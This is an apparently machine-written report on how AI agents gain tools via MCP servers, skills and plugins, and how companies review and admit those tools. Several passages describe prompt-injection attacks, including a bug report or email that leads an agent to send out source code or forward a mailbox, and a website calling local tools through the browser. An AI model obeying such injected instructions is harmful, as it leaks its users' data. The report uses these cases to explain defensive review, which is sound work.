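# Extensibility and reviewability in AI agent tool ecosystems

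## How agents gain tools and what it means to review one

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to propose the next action. The agent acts on the outside world only through tools. A tool is any function, service or package of instructions that lets an agent do something it could not do before, such as run a command, query a database or comment on a bug report.

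Adding a tool requires no change to the model and can take minutes, so an agent's abilities can keep growing long after its makers release it. Someone has to decide which tools an agent may use, and on what evidence. Checking every new tool carefully slows this growth, and the delay can push developers towards tools that nobody has examined.

### A coding agent and an issue tracker

A company's issue tracker holds its bug reports and feature requests. If a developer's coding agent cannot reach the tracker, the developer has to paste each issue into the chat and update the tracker by hand afterwards. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes this user as the model's hands, carrying out suggested steps one by one while the model guesses at whatever it cannot see. Once the agent can reach the tracker, the developer can make a single request instead. *Connect Claude Code to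 tools via MCP*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to add the feature described in issue ENG-4521 and create a pull request (a proposed code change that colleagues can inspect and merge).

Claude Code is a harness, the software around the model that loads tools, runs them and enforces permissions. It can reach the tracker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools and data. It connects to an MCP server, a program on the developer's machine or on the internet that offers tools over MCP. The MCP documentation uses the term "host" for the application on the agent's side. Before MCP, linking M applications to N tools could take up to M × N separate integrations (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). Now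 the tracker's vendor can write one server that works with every harness that follows the standard.

That server might offer tools named `search_issues`, `read_issue` and `add_comment`. When the harness requests the list, the server returns a definition of each tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's July 2026 specification, specifies that a definition contains a unique name, a plain-language description and a schema for the tool's parameters, plus some optional fields. The model uses these definitions to choose a tool and fill in its parameters, and the harness sends the call. The definition does not include the code that will run.

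A skill, by contrast, is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. The company might write one that explains how it labels bugs and when to close a ticket, and add a script that compiles a weekly summary. The only required file is `SKILL.md`, which opens with a name and a short description. Skills load in stages, as Li and colleagues describe. At startup, the harness gives the model the name and description of every installed skill. The model opens the full instructions when a request seems to call for them, and it reads further files or runs scripts only as the instructions direct. When a script runs, the model receives its output but not its source code.

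A Claude Code plugin bundles components so that a user can install them together. Anthropic's *Plugins overview* lists skills, MCP servers and hooks among these components. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as after every edit. A tracker plugin could contain the server, the labelling skill and a hook that checks each change for an issue number.

### Five routes into the agent

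The tracker tools could arrive by any of five routes. In Claude Code, whose behaviour other harnesses need not share, the decision and the record look like this:

| Route | Who decides | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the harness | The harness's developer, sometimes with a switch for the user | The version of the harness in use |
| A line of configuration | Whoever edits the settings, often one developer | An entry with the server's name and its address or launch command, in a private file or a shared one |
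| Marketplace install | The publisher picks the contents; the user picks the plugin | A settings entry that marks the plugin as enabled |
| Discovery at run time | The server's operator changes the list; the model picks from it | No change to the configuration entry |
| A tool the agent writes | The user who requests it, or the agent within its permissions | Files on disk, with a history only if someone commits them to version control |

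Claude Code comes with several built-in servers. Some are on by default, but `computer-use`, which lets the agent operate the desktop, is off until the user enables it. Anyone who adopts a harness also accepts its default tools.

Adding a server through configuration takes one command. By default, Claude Code writes the new entry to a file in the developer's home directory, so colleagues won't find it in the project's repository. With the project scope option, Claude Code writes the entry to `.mcp.json`, which the team can commit, and each colleague who then opens the project interactively is asked to approve the server. Non-interactive runs and cloud sessions can't show that prompt, so Claude Code loads the server without approval unless someone has blocked it in the settings.

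A marketplace is a public site where third parties publish tools for others to install. Anthropic uses the word more broadly, for any list of plugins and their locations, including one that a coworker keeps. In a Claude Code session, the install command first opens a details pane, which can list the skills, hooks and servers the plugin will add. The user then chooses whether to enable the plugin for one project, for all projects or for every collaborator. According to Anthropic's installation guide, the pane may show only a notice that components "will be discovered at installation" if the plugin comes from a custom marketplace. The harness also installs any plugins that the chosen one declares as dependencies. A plugin from any source can run code with the user's privileges.

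Tools discovered at run time leave the least record for a reviewer to examine. The MCP specification allows a server to change its tool list and notify connected harnesses when it does. Claude Code then refreshes the list without reconnecting. If the tracker's operator adds a `delete_issue` tool on Tuesday, the agent can have it that day, with no change to a configuration entry that someone wrote months earlier. The specification also lets the list depend on the credentials sent with the request, so a reviewer who lists the tools with a restricted account may see fewer than the agent will.

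Finally, the agent can write the tool itself. Anthropic publishes a plugin that has Claude ask what the user needs and then set up the skeleton of a new MCP server. A skill is even easier to write because it can be a single text file.

### Extensibility, reviewability and friction

Extensibility is how quickly and easily someone can make a new tool and connect it to an agent. Li and colleagues rate the expertise needed to create and publish an extension as medium for an MCP server and low for a skill, which anyone who can write clear instructions can produce.

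Reviewability is how far someone can establish, before an agent uses a tool, what was added, who supplied it and what it can do. Some of these can be easier to establish than others. When a vendor hosts its own tracker server, the developer can identify the operator and read the tool definitions but cannot inspect the code on the vendor's machines. Every line of a skill may be open to inspection, but it is still hard to establish what the skill can do, because nothing guarantees that its instructions match the description at the top of the file, and a model may act on the same sentence differently from one request to the next.

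Onboarding friction is the time and effort it takes to get a tool working. It applies to one person's attempt to get one tool, whereas extensibility describes the whole arrangement. Waiting for a reviewer is only part of it, because the developer also has to obtain credentials and configure the tool correctly. For example, Claude Code skips a server whose entry has a web address but no declared connection type, and it uses an access token exactly as pasted, including any stray spaces. Fixing such problems can take an afternoon and doesn't show whether the tool is safe. A company that finds its process slow should measure setup time and waiting time separately before attributing the delay to reviewers.

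### Four activities that share the name "review"

A company that claims to review its agents' tools may mean that a person reads each tool's code, skill instructions or server definitions. The reviewer works out what the tool does and whether it needs the access it requests. This is slow, and the reviewer can assess only the material available to them.

Reviewing a tool may mean scanning it with a program that searches for suspicious patterns. A scanner can cover far more tools than a person can read; Li and colleagues cite one study that covered 42,447 skills. A clean result shows only that the scanner found none of the patterns it looks for, so the reviewer may still not know what the tool does.

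People may approve an installation after reading the tool, scanning it or doing neither. Approval that determines what an organisation's agents may use is called admission. An individual user can make a similar decision in a second. Docker, a company that makes software for packaging and running programs, reproduces a Claude Code prompt whose first option is "Use this and all future MCP servers in this project". A user who picks it also approves servers that nobody has yet proposed or read.

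Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap" in installation approvals for skills. The user reads about the actions a skill declares, but approving it authorizes every action open to the agent, including those the skill never mentioned. The approval also persists into later sessions and covers any changes the author later makes to the skill's text. A harness can limit the agent's actions by confining it to certain files or network addresses, but the skills standard does not require this.

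A user approves a single call at the moment of use, when the harness shows an approval prompt for a particular action, such as posting a given comment on issue ENG-4521. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny calls and that the harness display a tool's inputs before sending them. The prompt shows what the agent is trying to do with the tool this time, but it doesn't show the code behind the tool, so a company that relies on the prompt alone has not reviewed the tool in the sense of reading its code.

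Any of these activities can also miss a danger that arises only from combining tools. According to the Model Context Protocol project's blog (2026), users routinely mix tools from several servers in one session, which makes risk a property of the session and not of any single server. Suppose outsiders can file bugs in the company's tracker, and separate reviews have found no fault with `read_issue` or a shell tool. An outsider could still hide an instruction in a bug report. The agent could read it through `read_issue` and then use the shell tool to send the company's source code to an address in the report.

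### What 70 agent projects show

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) is the broadest comparison of how harnesses handle tools, covering 70 publicly available agent projects. Wei found candidates through repository searches, references in related work and links from projects already on the list, and fixed the list on 23 March 2026. A project normally needed more than about 500 lines of code and some working infrastructure beyond a single call to a model. Wei excluded collections of prompts, thin wrappers and benchmark code. Of the 70 projects, 67 were open-source repositories, and the other three had enough public material to analyse. AI agents helped navigate the code, and human researchers made the final classifications. In a second check of 15 projects, initial agreement on individual fields was 94%.

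Eight projects (11.4%) hard-coded their tools in the source code and had no mechanism for adding more. The largest group, 24 projects (34.3%), used an explicit registry, an internal list to which developers add tools through a defined interface. Ten (14.3%) were built mainly around MCP and seven (10%) around plugins. So most of these projects are designed to accept new tools, and a registry at least gives a reviewer one place to find them.

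Oversight was less consistent. Wei reports that 17% of the projects ran tools with no isolation from the host machine and 40% kept no record of security events. Some projects gave agents substantial execution power with modest oversight, while others invested in safety early even though their agents could do comparatively little. Wei concludes that safety controls do not automatically mature as capabilities grow, and identifies a recurring tension between rapid extensibility and operational control.

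That conclusion seems plausible, but the study compared more and less capable projects at one moment and did not follow any of them as they grew. It is also a single-author preprint. Of the 70 projects, 16 are variants or relatives of one personal assistant, OpenClaw, so the percentages describe this sample better than they describe the agents people use. The statistics on which features occur together are less trustworthy than the plain counts. Wei reports that 89% of projects combine container isolation with structured security policies, although only 31% have container isolation at all.

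### Where the two aims conflict

Reviewing a tool takes time, and if the review has to come before first use, the developer waits. Tool design creates a less obvious conflict, because the features that make an extension easy to add often leave a reviewer with little to check. Li and colleagues trace this through three generations. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI launched in 2023, ran on the provider's servers, could perform only the operations in a typed manifest, and went through mandatory review before publication. MCP dropped the mandatory review and allowed servers to run on the user's machine. Skills replaced the typed interface with free text. Each step let more authors build more kinds of extensions, but left reviewers with fewer fixed properties to check. OpenAI shut down the plugins in April 2024. Li and colleagues attribute their low adoption to the programming skill they demanded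 and the narrow range of tasks they could express, so this history doesn't show that review caused the shutdown.

In other cases, extensibility and reviewability do not conflict. Better error messages for a faulty configuration entry save time without reducing scrutiny. Committing `.mcp.json` spares every colleague the setup and creates a dated change that someone can inspect. A clear schema helps the model call a tool correctly and shows reviewers what input the tool accepts.

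The most useful case is a catalogue, an organisation's own list of admitted tools with their owners and versions. A developer who needs the tracker can find a working entry there instead of searching the internet, and a reviewer knows which version to examine and whom to ask about it. Wei observes that once a harness has more than a small set of tools, finding the right one becomes a bottleneck before the number of tools does, so the catalogue would be worth keeping even for a company with no interest in security. The first team to request the tracker server still waits as long as before, but later teams wait less if the approved version still meets their needs.

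## Deciding how much review each tool gets

If a company gives every tool the same full review before adding it to its catalogue, a developer waits as long for approval of a documentation search tool as for one that can delete all the email in a mailbox. Companies that have described their processes in public tend to sort tools by risk and save the slow checks for those that could do the most harm.

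### Six questions for sorting a tool

A reviewer can sort most tools by asking whether they only read or also change things, what data they touch, whether they take in untrusted content, whether they can send data out, where their code runs and who publishes them. These questions apply to each tool with a particular set of credentials. For example, a tracker server may offer both `search_issues` and `delete_issue`, which carry very different risks, and the company may be able to allow only the search. If the server uses a read-only account, `delete_issue` cannot delete anything.

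MCP lets a server's author label each tool with four optional hints. According to the Model Context Protocol project's blog, they indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether an agent can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If the author omits them, the harness should assume the riskiest answer for each. Many servers have no labels, and a malicious author can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The specification therefore requires harnesses to distrust the labels unless they trust the server. A reviewer can rely on the labels for the company's own servers but should test the tools on any other server.

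If the tool changes things, it matters whether someone can undo the change. For example, people can delete a mistaken comment from an issue but can't reliably take back an email. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and information technology, lists reversibility as a factor in the risk of an agent's actions, along with the scope of those actions and the agent's autonomy.

Data, untrusted content and outgoing messages are best considered together. The instruction hidden in a bug report, described earlier, is an example of prompt injection, an attack through material that an agent reads. Such an attack can steal data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, a combination that the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

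Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for designing agents. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes inside the company. An agent that obeys a malicious bug report and wipes a database breaks Meta's rule even if it sends nothing out.

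Even a tool that seems read-only, such as one that fetches web pages, can send data out, because an agent can put private text into the address it requests. Meta's example of a travel assistant therefore limits web requests to addresses that trusted sources have returned and excludes any that the agent constructed.

Where a tool's code runs determines what it can reach without going through the agent. A program on a developer's laptop may be able to read files and passwords there, while a program on a vendor's server receives only what the agent sends it. Who published the tool affects how much of the other answers a reviewer can take on trust.

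All of this depends on the agent's other tools, so a reviewer has to ask what the agent could do with the new tool and its existing ones together. Amazon has automated part of this check. Its central registry categorises servers against the three parts of the trifecta and scans agent configurations for dangerous combinations, according to *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026), a conference report from the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project.

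The answers can place a tool on one of three levels:

- Light review suits a tool that only reads, touches nothing confidential, comes from a known publisher and runs no outside code on employees' machines. Someone records an owner and a version, and automated checks do the rest.
- Standard review suits a tool that writes or reaches internal data. A person also reads the tool definitions, narrows the credentials and tries the tool out.
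- Full review brings in security and privacy specialists, who examine the publisher and any code they can get. A tool needs this if it can do damage that nobody can undo, if an unfamiliar publisher's code would run with an employee's privileges, or if it would complete Meta's set of three properties in some agent.

The boundaries are a matter of judgement, and a hospital and a game studio could reasonably draw them in different places.

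### Three tools sorted

| Question | Documentation search | Internal ticketing tool | Third-party email tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads or changes | Only reads | Creates and edits tickets | Reads, sends and deletes mail |
| Data | Public documentation | Bug reports, perhaps with customers' details | The user's mailbox |
| Untrusted content | Little, if only the vendor's staff write the pages | Yes, if outsiders can file tickets | Yes, since anyone can send an email |
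| Sends data out | Search queries go to the vendor | Yes, if outsiders can read tickets or receive notifications | Yes |
| Where code runs | The vendor's servers | The company's servers | The publisher's servers or the user's machine |
| Publisher | Known vendor | The company's own team | Outside company |
| Review | Light | Standard, or full if outsiders can file tickets | Full |

The documentation search is the easy case, but it still carries some risk. An agent working on confidential code might paste an error message into its query, which would send the vendor whatever the message contained. Most companies could accept that risk for a vendor they already deal with. If the search also covered a public forum, anyone could write text that the agent would read, so the tool would need another review.

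The review level for the ticketing tool depends on how the company sets up its tracker, which the tool definition won't show. If only employees can file tickets, an agent with this tool reaches private data and changes state but reads mostly trusted text. If customers can file them too, the agent has all three of Meta's properties. A comment on a customer's ticket may also trigger an email to that customer, which gives the agent an outgoing channel. The company can keep the tool at the standard level by showing the agent only tickets that employees wrote. Meta's example of an internal coding agent uses a similar filter and processes only data from people the company trusts.

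An email tool has all three properties as soon as someone connects it. Meta's example is an attacker who sends a message telling the agent to gather the contents of the inbox and forward them. To block the attack, Meta says the agent can read mail only from trusted senders, work without any sensitive data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. A company reviewing the tool might reject it as offered and admit a version that writes drafts but can't send them. Meta cautions that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and that its rule doesn't guard against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

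### How four companies admit tools

Microsoft gives the most detailed account of an admission process for MCP servers. The server's owner submits what Microsoft calls the contract, which declares what the server's tools do, what categories of data they touch and export, how callers log in, where the server runs and who is on call for it. The contract covers every sorting question except whether a tool takes in untrusted content, which later tests partly address.

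Microsoft next does static checks, which examine the server's files without running the server. The server's manifest must match the contract, any action with side effects must require consent, and access tokens must be short-lived and narrow in scope. The owner must supply a software bill of materials, which lists the software's components. Those components must be up to date, and the code must not contain passwords or keys.

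Microsoft then connects to the server as an agent's harness would. It compares the tool definitions the server returns with the contract, attempts prompt injection, and confirms that destructive actions trigger a request for consent. It also checks that the server can reach only approved network addresses and keeps working under load. Microsoft publishes the server to its catalogue only after security, privacy and responsible-AI reviews. On-call staff must also be in place, and the catalogue entry must be pinned to the approved version.

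Developers who choose from the catalogue don't repeat any of this. Microsoft describes a customer support team that picked an approved connector in Copilot Studio, its low-code product for building agents, and shipped a first version before lunch without filing a ticket. Riskier integrations need a named service owner and further reviews.

Microsoft presents this vetting as current practice, but other measures in its account are still goals. It hopes to detect servers that developers run on their laptops, log tool calls from end to end, and automatically block unknown servers until they pass vetting. Some statements could describe either practice or goals. For example, Microsoft "recommends" that remote servers sit behind a central gateway, but then asserts that there are no direct calls. It also says the programme has led to faster reviews and fewer unregistered servers, but gives no figures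 for either. Since detecting servers on laptops is still a goal, the reported fall in unregistered servers may partly reflect which servers Microsoft can detect.

Uber has more than 10,000 internal services, and its teams used to build their own connections to them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, based on a talk by two Uber managers, describes a central gateway that now creates the tools. Software reads the files that define each service's interface, and a language model writes the tool descriptions. Each service's owners decide which tools to expose and can correct the descriptions.

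Each correction becomes a pull request. According to *How Uber Runs 60K AI Agents*, a talk transcript, a security scanner examines the change, and if it finds no problems, the change goes live with the scan report attached. The speakers mention no security specialist on this path, so it resembles a light review even for tools that write. Uber compensates by using guardrails to block write operations to critical services and by automatically removing personal information from tool outputs.

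Uber puts third-party servers through more levels of gating, scanning and checks than internal ones, but the speakers don't say what the extra levels are. Engineers can add local or remote servers to their coding agents through a command-line program, and neither account explains whether the stricter checks apply to servers added this way. Uber's roadmap includes quality and reliability ratings in the registry, a tool that finds other tools, and a registry for skills.

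Cloudflare's *Scaling MCP adoption* (2026) describes how its employees make internal resources available to agents. An employee first gets approval from the company's AI governance team, then copies a template, writes the tool definitions and deploys the server on a platform that a central team maintains. The template denies write operations by default, keeps an audit log and manages credentials. Cloudflare estimates that setup takes minutes but doesn't report how long approval takes.

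Employees reach the servers through a portal that shows only the tools they are allowed to use. Administrators could, for example, give finance staff read-only tools for a code repository and give engineers both read and write tools. Cloudflare describes the approval step, template and portal as already in use, but several of its access policies are examples of what a company could do. Cloudflare sells the products it describes, so its claim that governance hasn't slowed adoption needs independent support.

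ByteByteGo's *How Pinterest Built a Production MCP Ecosystem* is a second-hand account based on details that Pinterest's engineers have made public. Pinterest's registry lists each server with its owning team, and only registered servers count as approved for production. Engineers may still run local servers for experiments. Each server gets a security review when a team first registers it. For sensitive data, the review also determines which business groups can connect. ByteByteGo doesn't say what else the review examines or whether low-risk servers get a shorter one.

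Pinterest built many small servers partly so that each could have its own access rule. Its data warehouse server admits only groups such as Ads and Finance, while a documentation server can be open to more people. The early complaints that ByteByteGo reports were about having to configure deployment and hosting before writing anything useful, so Pinterest built a shared pipeline that does this for teams. ByteByteGo describes these measures as already in place and gives no roadmap.

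### What the usage figures measure

| Company | Reported use | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No figures | None |
| Uber | Over 60,000 agent runs a week; over 1,500 agents active each month | Uber managers, in a talk |
| Cloudflare | 52 tools on four internal servers behind one portal | Cloudflare; no count of users or calls |
| Pinterest | 66,000 tool calls a month by 844 users; about 7,000 hours saved a month | Pinterest, through ByteByteGo; the hours rest on estimates by server owners |

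Pinterest's figure of 7,000 hours saved comes from multiplying the number of calls by the minutes that each server's owner thinks a call saves. The average is a little over six minutes per call. The owners base their estimates on light user feedback and a comparison with the old manual process, and ByteByteGo treats the total as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The date of these figures is also doubtful. ByteByteGo gives January 2025, but Anthropic released MCP only in November 2024, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. That would have given Pinterest about two months to build the system and attract 844 monthly users. January 2026 seems more likely, though that date is unconfirmed.

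The Agentic AI Foundation reports that 95% of Uber's engineers use Minions, the company's background coding agent. But in *How Uber Runs 60K AI Agents*, the speaker seems to apply the 95% to all of Uber's coding agents together.

High usage shows that these processes haven't stopped people from using tools, but not that the reviews work. None of the four accounts gives the typical wait for approval, the share of requests that reviewers refuse, or the number of dangerous tools they have caught. A company that copies one of these processes should collect those numbers itself.

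### Too many tools make agents choose badly

A catalogue should also stay small because agents work less well with too many tools. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective when available together. The agent may take more steps, cost more to run, recover poorly from errors or fail at the task.

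The researchers' example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several agents divide up a job. It can already use GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, through a web browser or the command line. Adding GitHub's MCP server creates a third route, and the system has to choose among the three at every step. Changes made through one route also may not carry over to the others. If an agent switches to another version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old one, and authorizing the MCP tool doesn't log the browser in.

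To see how often servers create the conditions for this, the researchers sampled Smithery, a public registry with over 7,000 servers, and added popular servers from Docker's hub. They started each server and removed those that were empty, broken or duplicate, which left 1,470. A program then listed each server's tools and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to plan test calls.

Most servers had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256, the next ten had more than 100 each, and GitHub's had 91. OpenAI advised at the time to aim for fewer than 20 at once. The researchers also found name collisions among 775 tools, and 32 servers offered a tool called `search`. Claude Code adds a prefix to each name so the harness can tell them apart, but the model still has to choose the right `search` tool.

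Tool outputs also caused problems. A model processes text in units called tokens, and its context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. The median tool returned 98 tokens per call, but one averaged 557,766, more than GPT-5's context window of 400,000. Of the 5,983 results that servers returned without an error flag, GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 as describing an error, so an agent could easily mistake a failed call for a successful one.

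The survey counted conditions that could cause interference but did not measure how often they made agents fail. The researchers cite performance losses of up to 85% with large tool sets and up to 91% with very long responses, but these are worst cases from other studies. Many popular servers require a login, which limited the testing. The models date from 2025, and the researchers expected later ones to handle large tool sets better.

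Harness developers have since reduced how much of the context window tool definitions take up. David Soria Parra, a co-creator of MCP, said that MCP tools once used 22% of a 200,000-token window in Claude Code, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. That fell to almost nothing when Claude Code began to search for tools and load them as needed. Cloudflare saw a similar reduction when it replaced its portal's 52 tool definitions, which used about 9,400 tokens, with two tools that search for and run the others and use about 600. However, an agent that finds four ticketing tools still has to choose one.

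A reviewer should therefore ask whether the catalogue already contains a tool for the job. If it does, the requester should have to explain what the new one adds. Admitting individual tools instead of whole servers also helps. Uber lets agent builders select single tools from a server and preset some of the tools' parameters, so the model has fewer choices to get wrong. A shorter list of tools also leaves fewer combinations to check for security.

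### Who reviews, where tools run and what happens by default

Central reviewers can apply one standard, see which tools an agent would have together, and build up experience with unusual cases. But every team has to wait for the same few people, and some developers may bypass them. Delegated reviewers are the engineers who own a service, so they know which of its operations are dangerous. However, they may want their tool listed quickly, and they can't know what other tools an agent will have.

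A mixed arrangement seems best for most companies. Service owners can decide what to expose from their own systems, subject to automated checks they can't switch off, while a central team handles third-party tools and risky combinations. Uber's setup is close to this. The arrangement depends on the automated checks being good enough, and a clean scan is weak evidence that a tool is safe.

Cloudflare argues strongly for remote servers. With local servers, each employee chooses the source and version and has to keep the server up to date, and administrators can't manage any of it. Remote hosting gives the company one place to apply logins, logging and access rules. Pinterest chose remote hosting too, accepting slower calls. Local servers are also harder to detect. Cloudflare can search network traffic for signs of unapproved remote servers, but messages between a harness and a server on the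 same laptop never cross the network.

Local servers still make sense for experiments and for work on files that should stay on the machine. Microsoft's researchers point out that MCP had no standard way to pass a local file to a remote server. Running a third-party tool locally also keeps the data off the publisher's servers, unless the program sends it there.

A server that runs locally can still be attacked from the internet. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh showed that a malicious website can use a visitor's browser to call tools on a server running on the visitor's machine. The attack took about three seconds in Chrome and worked against software from Google and Docker, among others. A server can block it by checking which site a request came from. Microsoft's approach is to run local servers in containers, which restrict the files and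 network addresses the servers can reach.

A company also has to decide how to treat tools that nobody has reviewed. If it blocks them by default, agents can use only tools on an approved list. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed, the guidance recommends approved tool lists and trusted registries for third-party components. The NSA has separately called MCP's design "flexible and underspecified", which leaves more for each company to check.

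The case for allowing tools by default is that many are harmless and people can't always tell which ones they need until they have tried them. The company can block known bad tools and rely on a sandbox, a restricted environment, to limit the damage from the rest. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that developers of autonomous agents often prefer sandboxes because they regard confirmation prompts as friction. This approach works only if the sandbox limits the harm the agent can do. An agent with a developer's normal credentials can do harm through approved systems without leaving the sandbox.

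The default can vary by environment. A company could let developers try any tool in a sandbox with invented data and no company credentials, and require admission before the tool touches real data. Under Meta's rule, that sandbox leaves out private data, so an attacker who uses prompt injection there has little to steal. Developers can also use the sandbox to gather evidence for the reviewer, since a week of test calls shows which of a server's tools the team needs.

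## What developers do when approval is slow or setup is hard

When a developer needs a tool to work with real data, a sandbox isn't enough, and the tool has to go through admission. Some of the work this takes helps the reviewer decide, while the rest only uses up the developer's time. A company that wants fewer people to avoid its process needs to know which work helps the reviewer, and whether delay is why people avoid the process.

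### Useful effort and wasted time

Suppose a developer requests the tracker server and has to state which of its tools the agent will use and whether the tickets contain customers' details. Answering might take twenty minutes, and the developer may have to read the tool definitions for the first time. But the answers can change the reviewer's decision. If the agent only needs `search_issues` and `read_issue`, the reviewer can issue a read-only account and may be able to choose a lighter review.

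An approved server may still fail to start. Bedor, in *MCP is a Fad*, reports that this is the most common complaint in the support channels of open-source coding agents. MCP gives a server no way to declare what other software it needs, and a harness passes on only a few of the user's environment variables (the settings that tell programs where to find things) when it launches a server. A server that runs from the developer's own terminal may therefore fail inside the agent. Bedor is arguing against MCP and doesn't count the complaints, so their frequency is uncertain. But fixing such a failure, like fixing a faulty configuration entry, gives the reviewer no information for judging the server.

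The same step can be useful for one request and wasteful for the next. The first team to describe the tracker's data gives the reviewer new information, but a fifth team that enters the same description adds nothing unless its agent will use the server differently. A company can drop any question on its form if no answer would change the review or the permissions. Waiting in a queue also adds no information unless someone uses the time to examine the tool.

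### How a delay might lead to bypass

The usual argument that friction causes bypass has four steps:

1. Waiting for approval costs the developer something.
2. An unapproved substitute is at hand.
3. Nobody is likely to notice if the developer uses it.
4. The developer therefore uses the substitute instead of waiting.

Stacklok, which sells an MCP registry, makes this argument with an example in *Shadow MCP* (May 2026). If finding an approved server takes three days and a support ticket, developers will use one they found on GitHub, and if it takes ten seconds, they'll have no reason to. That sounds right, but Stacklok offers no data on it, and the argument can fail at any of the four steps.

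The best evidence on how developers respond to slow approval or hard setup comes from research on office security that predates AI agents. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The actual and anticipated burdens and benefits of complying were key factors in the decision. People comply up to a point, after which compliance declines. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that summarises the research, adds that the burden an employee perceives matters more than the measurable burden, and that it accumulates across tasks such as passwords, encryption and software patches. So a developer might skip a ten-minute form because of everything else the company had asked for that week.

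The budget is a metaphor with no units. Seventeen interviews can suggest that people have a limit, but a company can't use them to work out how many days of waiting would reach it.

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of one multinational company. They use "shadow security" to mean the measures that security-conscious employees devise when they think they can't comply with official policy. All 118 understood the importance of the information they handled, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Yet 38 said they sometimes made their own security arrangements because IT support was slow or access took too long to set up, and 13 described people using colleagues' logins. One recalled a new team member who used other people's logins for about four months and got his own access only when he was about to leave.

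Being blocked outright had a similar effect. Security mechanisms had blocked the work of 53 participants, and 43 said they had resorted to unofficial practices in response. One had senders change file extensions to get past the company's filter.

The borrowed login is the closest parallel to tool admission, because the employee was also waiting for someone to grant access. But the participants were volunteers who answered a notice in the company newsletter, so 38 out of 118 is a poor estimate of the share in that company and an even worse one for software developers in 2026. The interviewers didn't ask directly about infractions, so they may have missed some. The participants also had a reason to blame the system, because they were explaining their own conduct.

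Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Comply or Die Is Dead* (2013). From 126 interviews, they identified the perceived conflict between security and productive work as the key reason for non-compliance, and they confirmed this with a survey of 1,256 employees. The 2014 paper extends the 2013 paper's interview analysis, so the two aren't independent evidence. The survey covers many more people than the interviews, but it also relies on self-reports.

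Developers can turn to one of the many public MCP servers instead. According to Black Hat MEA's *Unknown AI, unknown risk*, the security vendor Endor Labs examined more than 10,000 of these servers and found that individuals rather than organisations had built 75% of them. It also found that 82% relied on sensitive functions such as file access, code execution or database queries, so a developer who picks one in a hurry may well get a tool that could do damage.

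A public server is a substitute only if it can reach what the developer needs. The company issues the credentials for an internal ticketing system, so a developer without them would have to borrow a colleague's, as some employees in the shadow security study did, or reuse a token issued for another purpose.

The agent may also be able to write a substitute. Bedor argues that coding agents can produce most such tools on the first try, and recommends local scripts over MCP servers for technical users. A developer waiting for the tracker server could have the agent write a short script that calls the tracker directly with a token the developer already has. If the company's admission process covers only MCP servers, the script would not need approval.

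An engineering leader at a large software company told Stacklok that the company ran four or five MCP servers. A discovery script then found about 30, with connections to production databases and customer data systems. That a simple script could find them suggests they were easy to detect and nobody had looked. Network searches can miss the unmanaged local servers that Cloudflare's *MCP governance* calls "Shadow MCP".

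Detection also deters people less if those who notice don't object. Kirlappos and colleagues found that line managers made many of the security decisions for their teams, although the three managers they interviewed had received no security training. They concluded that managers were complicit in the workarounds because the managers also put productivity first. In a workplace survey reported in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, three-quarters of employees who used unapproved AI tools admitted to sharing possibly sensitive information with them, and 57% of those employees said their direct managers knew.

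Even if waiting causes problems and a substitute is available, a developer can still wait, do the job by hand or drop the idea. A developer who uses an unapproved tool may also have a reason other than delay, such as an approved tool that does the job badly. In the *Journal of Accountancy* survey, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. Faster approval would not help people who want a tool that the company has already refused or never considered.

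### What surveys of unapproved tools count

Most of the recent figures on unapproved AI tools come from companies that sell security or development software, which alarming figures help them sell. The identity-software company Okta surveyed 292 executives and a group of knowledge workers for *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026). Black Duck, a security company, commissioned the survey of 831 engineers reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind*. ITPro's *Shadow AI is creeping its way into software development* draws on a report by the software company Harness. The figures in SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* come from the platform of Reco, a security vendor. Another security vendor, Cycode, produced *The State of Product Security in the AI Era Report*, and a post on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance,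 an industry body, cites a company's internal data.

| Source | Whose data | What they counted | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | Okta | Employees who admit using AI tools without approval | 52% |
| ITPro | Harness | Developers who don't use IT-approved tools | 52% |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Black Duck | Use and oversight of AI coding assistants | 97% use them; 30% have fully governed oversight |
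| SC Media | Reco | AI tools, including browser extensions and MCP servers | 80% ungoverned |
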